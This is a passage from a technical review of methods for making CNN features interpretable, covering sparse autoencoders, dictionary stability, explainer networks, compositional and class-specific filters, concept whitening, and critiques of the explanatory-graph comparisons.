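A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active, but it also makes the active ones too weak. If a single direction of length 1 accounts for an activation of size $a$, the loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a-\lambda/2$ instead of at $a$. A top-k autoencoder avoids this by using no penalty and instead keeping the $k$ largest feature activations and setting the rest to zero. Here $k$ is the number of active features, not the size of the dictionary.

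The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as the layer has filters, because researchers suspect that a network represents more features than it has filters. It could do this by using overlapping combinations of filters for features that rarely occur together. This idea, called superposition, would explain why so many filters respond to several unrelated features.

With more directions than filters, however, the same vector has many exact descriptions, and the sparsity penalty determines which one the autoencoder produces. Suppose the invented layer also represents "fur" as (0, 1). The vector (2, 2) could then mean two units of head, or two of wheel and two of fur. With all directions scaled to length 1, the penalty is 2.8$\lambda$ for the first description and 4$\lambda$ for the second, so the autoencoder represents the vector as a head. This would be wrong if the position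 showed a wheel next to some fur. Sparse features are therefore meaningful only if the network itself uses few features at once.

### Curve detectors and split neurons in InceptionV1

The first detailed results for a CNN came from InceptionV1, in which Olah and colleagues had found both clear and mixed units. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five of its early layers, with two to eight times as many dictionary directions as filters. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with strong activations to avoid wasting computing time on backgrounds. Training used about five billion activation vectors, counting repeats.

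Earlier researchers had found a family of filters in InceptionV1 that each detect curves at a particular orientation, with gaps between some of the orientations. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii and recorded how the autoencoder's features responded. Some features closely matched the known filters, and others filled several of the gaps. The network therefore represents curves at the orientations in those gaps, but only as combinations of filters, so examining the filters one by one would not reveal them.

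The autoencoders also split some mixed filters into separate features. One filter, which earlier researchers could not categorise, contributed to separate features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and more complex stripe patterns. Another responded to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

The most thoroughly tested case is a filter that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It contributed mainly to three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the third feature fell, and those of the two single-orientation features rose.

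This supports the view that the filter mixes two features, but is not conclusive. A stronger penalty favours whichever description needs less total activation, so the experiment shows only that describing the two curves separately needs less. Testing the connections to the next layer could provide evidence of whether later layers also treat the curves separately.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and does not claim to have shown a general trend systematically. Gorton quantifies the responses to artificial curves but does not report how many mixed filters became clearer or how many of the new features have an obvious meaning. Gorton at least chose examples carefully, looking at images from ten levels of activation instead of only the strongest.

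Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, moved on to five middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, which are closer to where one would look for object parts. The autoencoders were top-k, with 32 active features and a dictionary 16 times as large as the number of filters. Bozoukov trained each on about a billion activation vectors, taken from the ten positions with the strongest activation in each image.

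Each of these layers has parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the network concatenates their outputs. In branch specialisation, one branch mainly handles one kind of feature. Bozoukov found that the branch with 5 × 5 filters in mixed4b contributed heavily to features for animals in particular poses, such as facing left or right. Similar features appeared in the same branch of mixed4c, along with more general animal features. Those in mixed4d and mixed4e tended to be specific to a species. A branch with 1 × 1 filters, which cannot compare neighbouring positions, contributed strongly to features for colour.

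The paper also traces one chain of features through three layers. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds features for dogs' legs and white fur in mixed4d. This chain is easier to interpret than one made of mixed filters, but it is only one example.

Bozoukov measures specialisation by the share of a direction's length that comes from one branch. For features of animal parts in mixed4d, the 5 × 5 branch's share is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The branch has 64 of the layer's 528 filters, so if these figures are ratios of lengths, its share for a direction that uses every filter equally would be $\sqrt{64/528}$, or 0.35. Compared with that baseline, the specialisation would be real but moderate.

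Gorton reached a similar conclusion after assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. In an autoencoder trained on all the branches of a layer, even the most specialised features had only about 80% of their weight in the 5 × 5 branch, and many seemed to be spread across several branches. An autoencoder trained on a single branch would therefore miss some features, as labelling single filters does.

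These results suggest that an ordinary CNN contains features that are cleaner than its individual filters. They are only indirect evidence about the filter loss, because most of the features describe curves, boundaries, poses or species, and neither paper measures overlap with labelled parts or how steady a feature's peak is. Neither paper reports what happens to the unit for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs that Olah and colleagues described, which would be an obvious test.

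### Whether two runs find the same dictionary

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and a second run on the same activations can produce different directions. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how different. They scale all directions to length 1, pair each direction $v_j$ of one dictionary with a direction of the other, and choose the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average cosine similarity:

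$$\text{Stability}(V,V') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\cdot v'_{\pi(j)}$$

Two identical dictionaries score 1, whatever the order of their directions, and two dictionaries with no directions in common score close to 0. Fel and colleagues compared four runs that differed only in their random seed. The following figures are for DINOv2, a vision transformer, with 2,000 directions:

| Method | Share of variance reconstructed | Stability |
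|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with penalty | 0.839 | 0.710 |
| Top-k sparse autoencoder | 0.895 | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 0.899 | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.674 | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.893 | 0.927 |

JumpReLU is a sparse autoencoder in which a feature must exceed a learned threshold to count as active. Semi-NMF and convex NMF extend NMF to negative activations. Standard autoencoders reconstruct the activations much better than these NMF variants, but their directions are much less stable. Fel and colleagues plot the same comparison for four vision models, including the CNN ConvNeXt, and describe the same trade-off, but they give exact stability figures only for the transformer.

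They interpret a score of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the directions return in the second run and the other half are new. An average of 0.5 could equally mean that every direction has turned by 60 degrees. A researcher would have a reliable core of features only in the first case, so the distribution of the similarities matters as much as their average. In one of their examples, the second most important direction for "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58 with its counterpart in another run.

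A score can be low even when the features are meaningful. One run may find a single feature for dogs' heads, and another may find two, for heads facing left and heads facing right. If those two directions are perpendicular and the single feature's direction lies halfway between them, its similarity to each is 0.71. It can be paired with only one of them, so the other has to be paired with an unrelated feature. Both dictionaries would be reasonable descriptions at different levels of detail. Still, a researcher who reports a list of parts from one run cannot claim that it is the only list the network supports.

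### Tying the directions to real activations

To make the result more stable, Fel and colleagues restrict where the directions can lie. In an archetypal sparse autoencoder, each direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the invented layer, no average of (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0) can equal (0, 1), so the dictionary cannot contain "fur" unless some position in the data showed it.

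Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors would be too slow. They therefore summarise the data with 32,000 K-means centres, the rows of a matrix $C$, and allow small deviations:

$$V = QC + \Lambda, \qquad Q \ge 0, \quad \text{each row of } Q \text{ sums to } 1, \quad \lVert\Lambda\rVert^2 \le \delta$$

Training adjusts $Q$ and $\Lambda$ while $C$ stays fixed. This relaxed version reached a stability of 0.927 on DINOv2 and had almost the same reconstruction quality as the top-k autoencoder.

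The gain is large, but the constraint may not be its only cause. The published code starts $Q$ as an identity matrix, so each direction begins at one of the centres. If the four runs used the same centres, they also began with the same dictionary, whereas standard autoencoders usually begin with random ones. Fel and colleagues do not say whether they computed new centres for each run. Starting a standard autoencoder from the same centres would show how much of the stability comes from the constraint.

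Their mathematical argument does not resolve this. If two sets of activations $A$ and $A'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, they prove that the dictionaries satisfy

$$\lVert V-V'\rVert_F \le \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min\big(\lVert A\rVert_F,\lVert A'\rVert_F\big)$$

The second term remains even when the data are identical. It is so large that the inequality holds for any two dictionaries made of such averages, because no such dictionary can be larger than $\sqrt{k}\,\lVert A\rVert_F$. The bound therefore does not imply that two runs will agree, so the evidence for stability is empirical.

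Two other tests include ResNet-50. In the first, Fel and colleagues compared the dictionary with the directions that the final layer uses to recognise each category. They measured how similar each category's direction was to the closest one in the dictionary, then averaged over all categories. Top-k autoencoders scored between 0.23 and 0.33 on ResNet-50, depending on the size of the dictionary, and relaxed archetypal ones with the loosest setting scored about 0.62. On ConvNeXt, the same setting scored lower than the standard autoencoder when both had 512 directions (0.12 against 0.17), but much higher when both had 32,000 (0.56 against 0.17). A dictionary scores well on this test if it contains directions for whole categories, so the score is little evidence of how well it captures parts.

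The second test comes closer to the problem of mixed features. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, chosen from a set of 9 to 20. They gave each dictionary exactly as many directions as there were objects and checked whether each object's presence could be predicted from a single feature. On ResNet-50, the top-k autoencoder was 81.5% accurate, NMF variants 76–83%, and the archetypal autoencoder 96.3%.

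Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with twenty, so the standard methods did little better than that baseline at the upper end of the range. The archetypal result is clearly better. But the test used averaged activations of artificial images and gave each method the correct number of features, which nobody knows for a real layer.

On DINOv2, the archetypal dictionary also contained separate directions for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, which the standard dictionary separated less clearly. The filter loss aims for parts like these, but the evidence consists of selected examples from a transformer.

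Nobody has measured how consistent the filter loss's part detectors are across training runs. Retraining an interpretable CNN could also produce different detectors, but they would belong to a different network, whereas two dictionaries that disagree are competing descriptions of the same network.

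## Other ways to build interpretable filters during training

Unlike dictionary methods, the filter loss changes the network and trains its filters to represent object parts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, tried to represent parts without changing the original network. They trained a second network, the explainer, on the finished network's activations and applied the filter loss only to the explainer. Other researchers change the network but avoid some of the filter loss's assumptions, such as that a part is compact or belongs to a single category.

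### An explainer attached to a finished network

The explainer takes the activations just below the original network's top convolutional layer and passes them through two parallel tracks. The interpretable track has two convolutional layers with the filter loss, each followed by a mask layer. The ordinary track has one convolutional layer with neither, and carries textures and anything else that filters with a single peak cannot represent. The explainer scales both outputs to the same average strength and adds them up:

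$$x_{\text{enc}} = p\,x_{\text{interp}} + (1-p)\,x_{\text{ordin}}$$

The weight $p$, between 0 and 1, is learned. Two fully connected layers then try to reproduce the activations of the corresponding layers in the original network. Training minimises

$$\mathrm{Loss} = \sum_{l}\lambda_l\,\lVert x_l - x_l^*\rVert^2 \;-\; \eta\log p \;+\; \sum_f \lambda_f\,\mathrm{Loss}_f$$

where $x_l^*$ is the original network's activation in layer $l$ and $x_l$ is the explainer's reconstruction. The first term is the distillation objective, the second rewards a large $p$ so that the ordinary track doesn't do all the work, and the third is the filter loss. The explainer therefore drops the assumption that everything a layer passes on can take the form of object parts.

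Zhang and colleagues say they use no labels to train the explainer, but they compute the gradient of the filter loss as in the interpretable CNN, a calculation that requires category labels.

They did not compare the explainer with the interpretable CNN, but the ordinary networks have the same scores in both lines of work, so the results can be put side by side. These are for the single-category tests on VOC Part:

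| Network | Instability: ordinary | Instability: explainer | Instability: interpretable CNN | Errors: ordinary | Errors: explainer | Errors: interpretable CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.096 | 0.088 | 4.60% | 8.20% | 6.07% |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.090 | 0.096 | 1.34% | 6.12% | 4.61% |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.097 | 0.088 | 3.18% | 8.58% | 5.83% |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.094 | 0.089 | 2.26% | 10.97% | 4.53% |

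The explainer's filters are nearly as steady as the interpretable CNN's, and steadier for VGG-16. On the birds of CUB200-2011, the explainer's instability is 0.049 for VGG-16, against 0.076 for the interpretable CNN, but 0.082 for VGG-M, against 0.065. The gain over ordinary networks is smaller when one network distinguishes several animals, with instability for VGG-16 falling only from 0.128 to 0.109. The mask may account for much of these gains, as it does in the interpretable CNN, but Zhang and colleagues give no figures for an explainer with the mask alone.

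To measure how much information the explainer loses, they fed its reconstructed activations back into the original network and counted the errors. Their main text gives only the multi-category results, where the error rate rises from 2.03% to 2.17% for VGG-16 and from 5.95% to 6.97% for VGG-S. The single-category results, in the appendix, are much worse. The error rate for VGG-16 rises by 4.8 percentage points, so the reconstructed activations must change the network's prediction on at least 4.8% of the images. The original network is as accurate as before, but the explainer's parts cannot explain its predictions on those images.

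The two-track structure itself allows a low error. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same two tracks to classify images instead of reconstructing activations, the error for VGG-16 was 1.76%. They rightly don't count this version as an explanation, because it learns from the labels and not from the network it is supposed to explain.

They also report $p$ as the share of the signal that comes from interpretable features. On VOC Part, it averages 0.87 for single-category VGG-16 networks and 0.71 for AlexNet. But the loss directly rewards a high $p$, and the ordinary track could strongly affect the prediction even if it contributes little activation. Removing that track and measuring the drop in accuracy would be a better test.

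*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that also starts from a trained CNN. It identifies channels that respond to several concepts and splits each into multiple channels that respond to one concept each. Researchers can then go back to studying individual channels instead of directions.

### Groups of filters that share a region

The explainer keeps the templates of the filter loss, and with them the limit to compact parts. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* replaces the templates with agreement between filters. Shen and colleagues divide the filters of a layer into $K$ groups, $A_1$ to $A_K$, and train the filters in each group to respond to the same region. This can be a part with a complicated outline or something with no fixed shape, such as the sky behind a bird. The similarity of two filters is 1 plus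 the correlation between their feature maps across the training images. For group $k$, let $S_k$ be the total similarity among its own filters, counting each pair in both orders and each filter with itself, and let $R_k$ be the total similarity between its filters and those in the other groups. Training then minimises

$$\mathrm{Loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{S_k}{S_k+R_k}$$

The loss is low when filters correlate strongly within their group and weakly with filters in other groups. With two groups of two filters, if the filters in each group are perfectly correlated and the groups are uncorrelated, each group's fraction is 8/12 and the loss is −1.33. If all four filters are identical, each fraction is 8/16 and the loss is −1.

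Finding the best groups for given network weights is a standard clustering problem, so Shen and colleagues regroup the filters after each pass through the training images. They use five groups for most tests and 16 for networks that distinguish several animals. These networks also have a second loss, which uses category labels to make images of the same animal activate the same groups.

Unlike the filter loss, this loss discourages the filters from all detecting heads. But it drops the rule of one peak per image. If the two filters in the first group each respond to both a cat's head and its leg, they are still perfectly correlated, and the loss stays at −1.33 as long as the other group is uncorrelated with them. The loss discourages this mixture only if another group already responds to one of the two parts. A compositional CNN can therefore contain a whole group of filters that each respond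 to more than one part.

Shen and colleagues considered location instability unsuitable for regions such as sky, so they introduced two other metrics. The first, inconsistency, is based on the share $P_j$ of a filter's active area that lies on concept $j$, such as head, torso, legs or background:

$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j$$

It is 0 for a filter that stays on heads and 1 bit for a filter whose area is split evenly between heads and legs. Unlike part interpretability, it therefore shows when a filter has a second meaning. The second metric, diversity, is the share of the image covered by the active areas of at least 20% of the filters.

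At equal diversity, compositional CNNs were more consistent than both ordinary and interpretable CNNs, but Shen and colleagues show this only as curves, without numbers. They also found that compositional CNNs always had higher diversity than interpretable ones. This is partly because diversity is defined by area, and the templates of the filter loss keep each filter's area small. A single filter that covered the whole image would explain every pixel without distinguishing any part.

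The ordinary CNNs in this test were hardly more consistent than feature maps shuffled randomly between images. This is hard to reconcile with Network Dissection's evidence that ordinary filters match concepts far better than random directions. The most likely explanation is that the inconsistency score averages over all filters and uses only a few broad concepts, so a minority of clear detectors would barely affect it.

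The accuracy figures are more precise. The table gives them in per cent for the networks that Shen and colleagues compared with the interpretable CNN:

| Network | Test | Ordinary | Interpretable CNN | Compositional CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VOC Part, one animal | 98.66 | 95.39 | 97.12 |
| VGG-16 | VOC Part, six animals | 89.71 | 91.60 | 87.51 |
| VGG-16 | CUB200-2011 | 99.86 | 96.51 | 99.27 |
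| VGG-16 | CelebA (faces) | 90.47 | 89.11 | 90.70 |
| ResNet-18 | VOC Part, one animal | 97.77 | 93.30 | 96.90 |
| ResNet-18 | CUB200-2011 | 99.81 | 97.12 | 98.49 |
| DenseNet-121 | VOC Part, one animal | 98.29 | 96.55 | 97.52 |
| DenseNet-121 | CUB200-2011 | 99.92 | 99.22 | 98.83 |

The compositional CNN was more accurate in six of the eight tests. The interpretable CNN was clearly better at distinguishing the six animals, and it also beat the ordinary network on that test. The VGG-16 comparison is not quite fair. Shen and colleagues added batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's activations, to their VGG networks, but their VOC Part figures for the interpretable CNN are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for networks without it.

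The table also shows that the filter loss can be used on networks with skip connections, although Zhang and colleagues had considered it unsuitable for them. In the single-animal tests on VOC Part, it lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on ResNet-18 and 1.7 on DenseNet-121, compared with less than one point for the compositional CNN.

*Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024) reweighted the training images according to how consistent their explanations were, which raised the compositional CNN's accuracy on CUB200-2011 by 7.2%. This gain does not show whether the compositional CNN's filters are clearer than those trained with the filter loss.

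*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) also pushes the filters in a group to be active in similar regions. It does so in every layer and adds a penalty that leaves only a few groups with a large weight.

### Filters for one category

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) groups the interpretable and compositional CNNs with a method that does not use object parts. That method, from *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), is meant to make each filter in the last convolutional layer respond to only one category or a few similar ones. It requires only classification labels.

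Their method learns a matrix $G$ of gates with values between 0 and 1, one for each category and filter. In some training epochs, the network multiplies each filter's activations by its gate for the image's true category. A filter with a gate of 1 for cats, 0.3 for dogs and 0 for horses passes on its full response to a cat, 30% of its response to a dog and nothing for a horse. In the other epochs, and during testing, the network runs without gates. The whole objective is

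$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y,\tilde y) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\tilde y^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d\big(\lVert G\rVert_1, g\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is the usual classification loss, $y$ is the true category, and $\tilde y$ and $\tilde y^G$ are the predictions without and with gates. The last term penalises the gates when their sum exceeds a limit $g$. Each filter must keep at least one gate at 1.

The gated prediction alone would not make filters specific, because the final layer could recognise a cat from the set of open gates even if every filter fired equally for all images. But the ungated network uses the same weights, so it can classify a cat only if its filters produce a similar pattern without the gates. Liang and colleagues confirmed that the average activations for correctly classified images of a category point in nearly the same direction as the category's gates.

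The filter loss requires separate leg filters for cows and horses, whereas the gates let both animals share one. But the gates don't depend on where a filter responds, so a filter that fires on a cat's head and legs satisfies their objective as well as one that fires only on the head.

The filters became more specific. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, the average mutual information between a filter's activation and its best category rose from 0.112 to 0.160. The maximum possible is about 0.325, if the figures use natural logarithms. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters with high gates for planes, the network could no longer recognise planes, whereas an ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of filters that planes activated most.

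The effect of the gates on accuracy depends on the number of categories. Accuracy was 91.9% with gates and 91.7% without them on CIFAR-10, and 85.2% with gates and 84.5% without them on six animals from Pascal VOC. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8% with gates. The last layer there has only 512 filters, and the learned gates add up to about 0.8 of a filter per category, even though categories can share filters. The filter loss would face the same shortage without letting categories share.

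Liang and colleagues also tested how well a single filter's feature map locates an animal. For cats, the average IoU was 0.47 with gates and 0.38 without. The target was the whole cat, so a filter for both head and legs would score higher than a pure head detector. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a filter represents a single part.

*PICNN* develops the same idea. It learns how strongly each filter corresponds to each category and, during training, randomly assigns filters to categories according to these values.

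### Axes aligned with labelled concepts

The gates use category names as concepts, so a concept can't be smaller or more general than a category. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) lets the researcher choose the concepts and supply example images for each. Its module replaces a batch normalisation layer.

The first step, whitening, shifts and mixes the channels so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated. If $z$ is the list of activations at one position, $\mu$ its mean and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, then

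$$\psi(z) = W(z-\mu), \qquad W^T W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Rotating the result leaves the channels uncorrelated, so the second step is free to choose the most useful rotation $Q$. It looks for the one that makes axis $j$, the column $\mathbf{q}_j$, respond most strongly to the examples $X_{c_j}$ of concept $j$:

$$\max_{Q^TQ=I}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X_{c_j}}\ \mathbf{q}_j^T\,\psi\big(z(x)\big)$$

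Chen and colleagues reduce each feature map to one number per image by taking the maximum in small areas and averaging these maxima. Training alternates between classification and this objective, updating the rotation once every 20 batches of images.

Concept whitening uses labelled examples instead of the filter loss's templates. These examples can come from a different dataset, and the concepts can be objects, textures or anything else a person can illustrate. Only these concepts are assigned an axis, so in a layer with 512 channels, seven concepts leave 505 axes without an assigned meaning.

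Adding the module has little effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues added it to networks already trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, and trained them for one more epoch. Accuracy changed from 53.6% to 53.3% for VGG-16, from 54.5% to 53.9% for ResNet-18, from 54.7% to 54.9% for ResNet-50 and from 55.3% to 55.5% for DenseNet-161. These are averages over runs with only three concepts each.

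One measure of how well the concepts separated is the ratio of the similarity of activations between concepts to the similarity within each concept. In ResNet-18, this ratio averaged 0.94 in the ordinary network and 0.35 with whitening. Without whitening, an extra loss that trained the channels to classify the concepts lowered it only to 0.85. A layer can therefore distinguish concepts well while still representing them in very similar directions.

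Chen and colleagues also tested how reliably each axis ranks images of its concept above images of 79 other concepts. They found that the axes generally did better than concept activation vectors and the best single filter of an ordinary network, but they did not compare the axes with the interpretable CNN. The meaning of an axis depends on its layer. In the second layer of ResNet-18, the images that most activated the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background, because a layer that early cannot represent an airplane.

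*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows that an axis can pass the usual purity checks and still carry information about other concepts. In a test with three concepts, two of which had an axis, a classifier could predict any of the three from any axis with over 95% accuracy. This is possible because the checks reduce an axis to one number per image, while later layers receive more detailed activations. The interpretable CNN could have the same problem, because a filter's peak may follow one part while the rest of its map carries information about something else. However, its mask layer limits what can pass to later layers, which concept whitening does not do.

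Whitening also forces the concept axes to be uncorrelated, even though real concepts often are correlated. Airplanes, for example, usually appear with sky. Chen and colleagues concede that the constraint may be too strict. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) presents a method meant to preserve the hierarchical relations between concepts while separating them. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2024) applies whitening to medical images, with clinical concepts on the axes.

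### Limiting the number of active features

A sparse autoencoder finds sparse features in a network that has already finished training. Wu (2025), in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, makes the network itself sparse. A Sparse Feature Network is a ResNet-18 with one additional step before its last layer. After averaging each of the 512 feature maps into one number, the network keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero, so its prediction is a weighted sum of at most $k$ features:

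$$\hat y = b + \sum_{j\in \text{top } k} w_j\, a_j$$

With $k = 4$, a person has to look at four terms at most. The step adds no weights and needs no labels for parts, concepts or categories. It replaces the templates of the filter loss with a limit on how many features can be active in each image.

Wu trained such networks on photographs of galaxies. One of them predicted metallicity, the abundance of oxygen relative to hydrogen, for 117,223 galaxies. Using only two features, it had a typical error of 0.087 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.22, compared with 0.085 for an ordinary CNN. One feature responds to red galaxies with a bright core and raises the estimate, and the other responds to blue discs seen from the side and lowers it.

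The second feature reflects a bias in the data. A telescope that views a disc from the side also picks up light from its metal-poor outskirts, which it would miss from the front. The network's features help astronomers see this bias, which would be hard to find in an ordinary CNN.

Wu also compared the sparse features with the main directions that PCA finds in an ordinary CNN. With two features, the error in metallicity was 0.086 for the sparse network and 0.175 for PCA. With eight, the error was 0.085 for the sparse network and 0.092 for PCA. The sparse network has an advantage in this comparison because training selects its features for predicting metallicity, whereas PCA selects directions only by how much they vary.

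The results are weaker evidence that each feature has a single meaning. The two main features are active in 99.6% and 87.9% of the galaxies, so they are more like general scales than detectors for particular structures. Their descriptions come from looking at the galaxies that activate them most. A network that predicts a single number can also work with very few features, but one that distinguishes hundreds of kinds of animals probably could not.

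The limit may even lead filters to combine object parts. If only four features can be active, a filter that responds to both a cat's head and its legs uses one of the four places, while separate filters would use two. The network also averages each map before selecting features, so a map with two peaks can be selected as easily as a map with one. Wu tested only galaxies, and neither part interpretability nor location instability applies to them.

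## Direct comparisons between the methods, and tests with people

In the decision-tree paper, Zhang and colleagues claim that the filter loss usually gives more meaningful features than the explanatory graph and activation constellations. None of their experiments compares it with either method.

### What the decision-tree experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues used three measures besides classification accuracy to check how closely a tree reproduces its network. One was prediction error, the average difference between the tree's score for an image and the network's, as a fraction of the highest score. For VGG-16, this error was 0.052 on both ILSVRC and VOC Part when the tree used the four or five broad groups of images in its second layer.

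Another measure tested the tree's estimates of how much each part contributed to the network's score. It compared each estimate with the fall in the score after removing the activations of all the filters named after that part. For birds, the average error was 0.013 of the network's score, ranging from 0.004 for the forehead to 0.028 for the breast. The published formula averages the differences without taking absolute values, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel, and the typical error for a single image may be larger.

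The remaining measure compared each filter's estimated and actual contributions by dividing the smaller by the larger, so a perfect match scores 1. With VGG-16, the second layer of the tree scored 0.21 to 0.23 and the hundredth layer scored 0.37 to 0.67. The leaves scored 1 because each leaf stores the exact linear rule for one image. A tree can therefore classify most images correctly even when its estimates of the filters' contributions are poor.

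These measures hardly depend on what the filters respond to. If Zhang and colleagues had assigned the part names at random, the prediction error and the match between filter contributions would have stayed the same. The error for parts would have measured how well the tree predicts the effect of removing an arbitrary group of filters.

The tree could still have provided a comparison with mining. As in the tree's linear rules, each activation $f_x$ contributes $g_x f_x$ to the score for a single image. One could use the explanatory graph's probability that node $V$ produced an activation to divide the contributions of an ordinary network's filters among the nodes:

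$$c_V = \sum_x P(V\mid \mathbf{p}_x,\mathbf{R},\theta)\; g_x f_x$$

The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so the contributions of the nodes and the noise component add up to the network's score minus the constant. In the earlier invented horse example, a filter had activations of 8, 6 and 3. If each had a weight of 0.5, the filter would contribute 8.5 to the score, with about 3.4 going to the head node, 2.6 to the neck node and 2.5 to noise. A large noise contribution would mean that the graph left out much of what the network used. Zhang and colleagues could have built trees on these contributions and on the filters of an interpretable CNN, then compared the results.

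### Where a direct test might have appeared

The group doesn't compare the methods directly in its other papers either. In both the conference and the journal paper, Zhang and colleagues compare the interpretable CNN only with ordinary networks and with versions that lack the filter loss or the mask. In their review of earlier work, they explain that mining aims to retrieve meaningful activations from noisy features, while the interpretable CNN aims to make the features themselves clearer.

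The explainer paper comes closest to giving a reason for the claim. In it, Zhang and colleagues write that earlier studies, including the explanatory graph, treat a filter's most notable component as its meaning, whereas the filter loss purifies the filter. This description of earlier studies fits part detector discovery and the constellation model, which give each channel one position per image, but not the explanatory graph, which divides each VGG-16 filter into 20 or 40 nodes because one component is not enough. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues compare the explainer with two layers of the network it explains, but not with any mining method.

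*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* cites both the interpretable CNN and the decision tree. It presents the interpretable CNN as a way to make a network encode clear features, and the graph as a way to explore everything in a network's convolutional layers. It doesn't test the interpretable CNN against the graph, although the group had already built both and used the same bird photographs for each. These papers contain no evidence that the group had compared the two when it published the claim, though someone else may have done so later.

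### The explanatory graph's baselines

Zhang and colleagues did compare the explanatory graph with other ways of finding part patterns. For the birds of CUB200-2011, they measured location instability relative to the head, back and tail:

| Features | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | VAE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filters | 0.1328 | 0.1346 | 0.1398 | 0.1944 |
| Explanatory graph | 0.0848 | 0.0858 | 0.0638 | 0.1066 |

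Two other baselines have only one instability figure each. Mid-level patches, a 2012 method by Singh, Gupta and Efros, searches photographs for recurring patches that distinguish one kind of image from another. Its instability was 0.1341, about the same as that of the three classifiers' filters. Part detector discovery, a 2014 method by Simon and colleagues, had an instability of 0.2291.

The graph's nodes are steadier than ordinary filters under this test. Their instability is 36% lower in the two residual networks, 45% lower in the VAE-GAN and 54% lower in VGG-16. For VGG-16, this means a typical variation of 20 pixels for the nodes and 44 for the filters in a 224-by-224-pixel image.

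The result for part detector discovery is harder to interpret. Two points placed at random in a square image would have an instability of about 0.175, so its channels did worse than chance. That seems too poor for a method that located birds' parts with an average error of 0.16 or 0.17 in its creators' own tests. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of its patterns they used. They took 500 from the other methods, but the original method had only 256 channels to choose from. We can therefore infer little from this baseline about how a well-tuned method of that kind would perform.

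The table does not include activation constellations. Both papers on the explanatory graph cite them as a way to discover objects in unlabelled images, but neither tests them. The claim thus groups together two mining methods that the researchers had not compared with each other or with the filter loss.

### How the selection favours the graph

Zhang and colleagues took the 500 highest-scoring nodes of each graph and the 500 filters with the strongest activations, so they selected the nodes more strictly than the filters. In the graph for VGG-16, the 500 nodes are the top 0.8% of 61,440. The paper doesn't specify which layers the filters came from. If they came from all four layers that the graph describes, they are 24% of 2,048 filters, and if they came only from the top layer, they are nearly all of its 512.

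The graphs for the residual networks have 15,360 nodes, and the selection kept 3.3% of them. The selection was stricter in VGG-16, which may partly explain why the graph's advantage is larger there.

The choice of images also matters. For each feature, they used only the 20 images with the highest scores. A filter's score depends on the strength of its activation, while a node's score is its activation multiplied by its spatial fit, which is higher when the activation lies where the graph expects it. If the expected position has a standard deviation of 15 pixels, an activation 30 pixels away has its score multiplied by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, so it must be more than seven times as strong to rank equally with one in the expected place. The ranking therefore tends to leave out images in which a node's activation is far from its expected position, although location instability is meant to measure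 such deviations.

It is hard to tell how much these choices lower the figure, but a calculation with invented numbers shows that the effect could be large. In this example, instability averages 0.10 across nodes, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and has a correlation of −0.5 with score. If both are normally distributed, the top 0.8% of nodes by score have an average instability of about 0.073. A reader who saw only that number would substantially underestimate the instability of the typical node.

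### The graph and the filter loss side by side

VGG-16 on CUB200-2011 is the only combination of network and dataset for which the group reports location instability for the graph, the interpretable CNN and the explainer. All three use the same landmarks:

| Features | Network they describe | Features averaged | Images per feature | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | ordinary, unchanged | best 500 of 61,440 | 20 | 0.064 |
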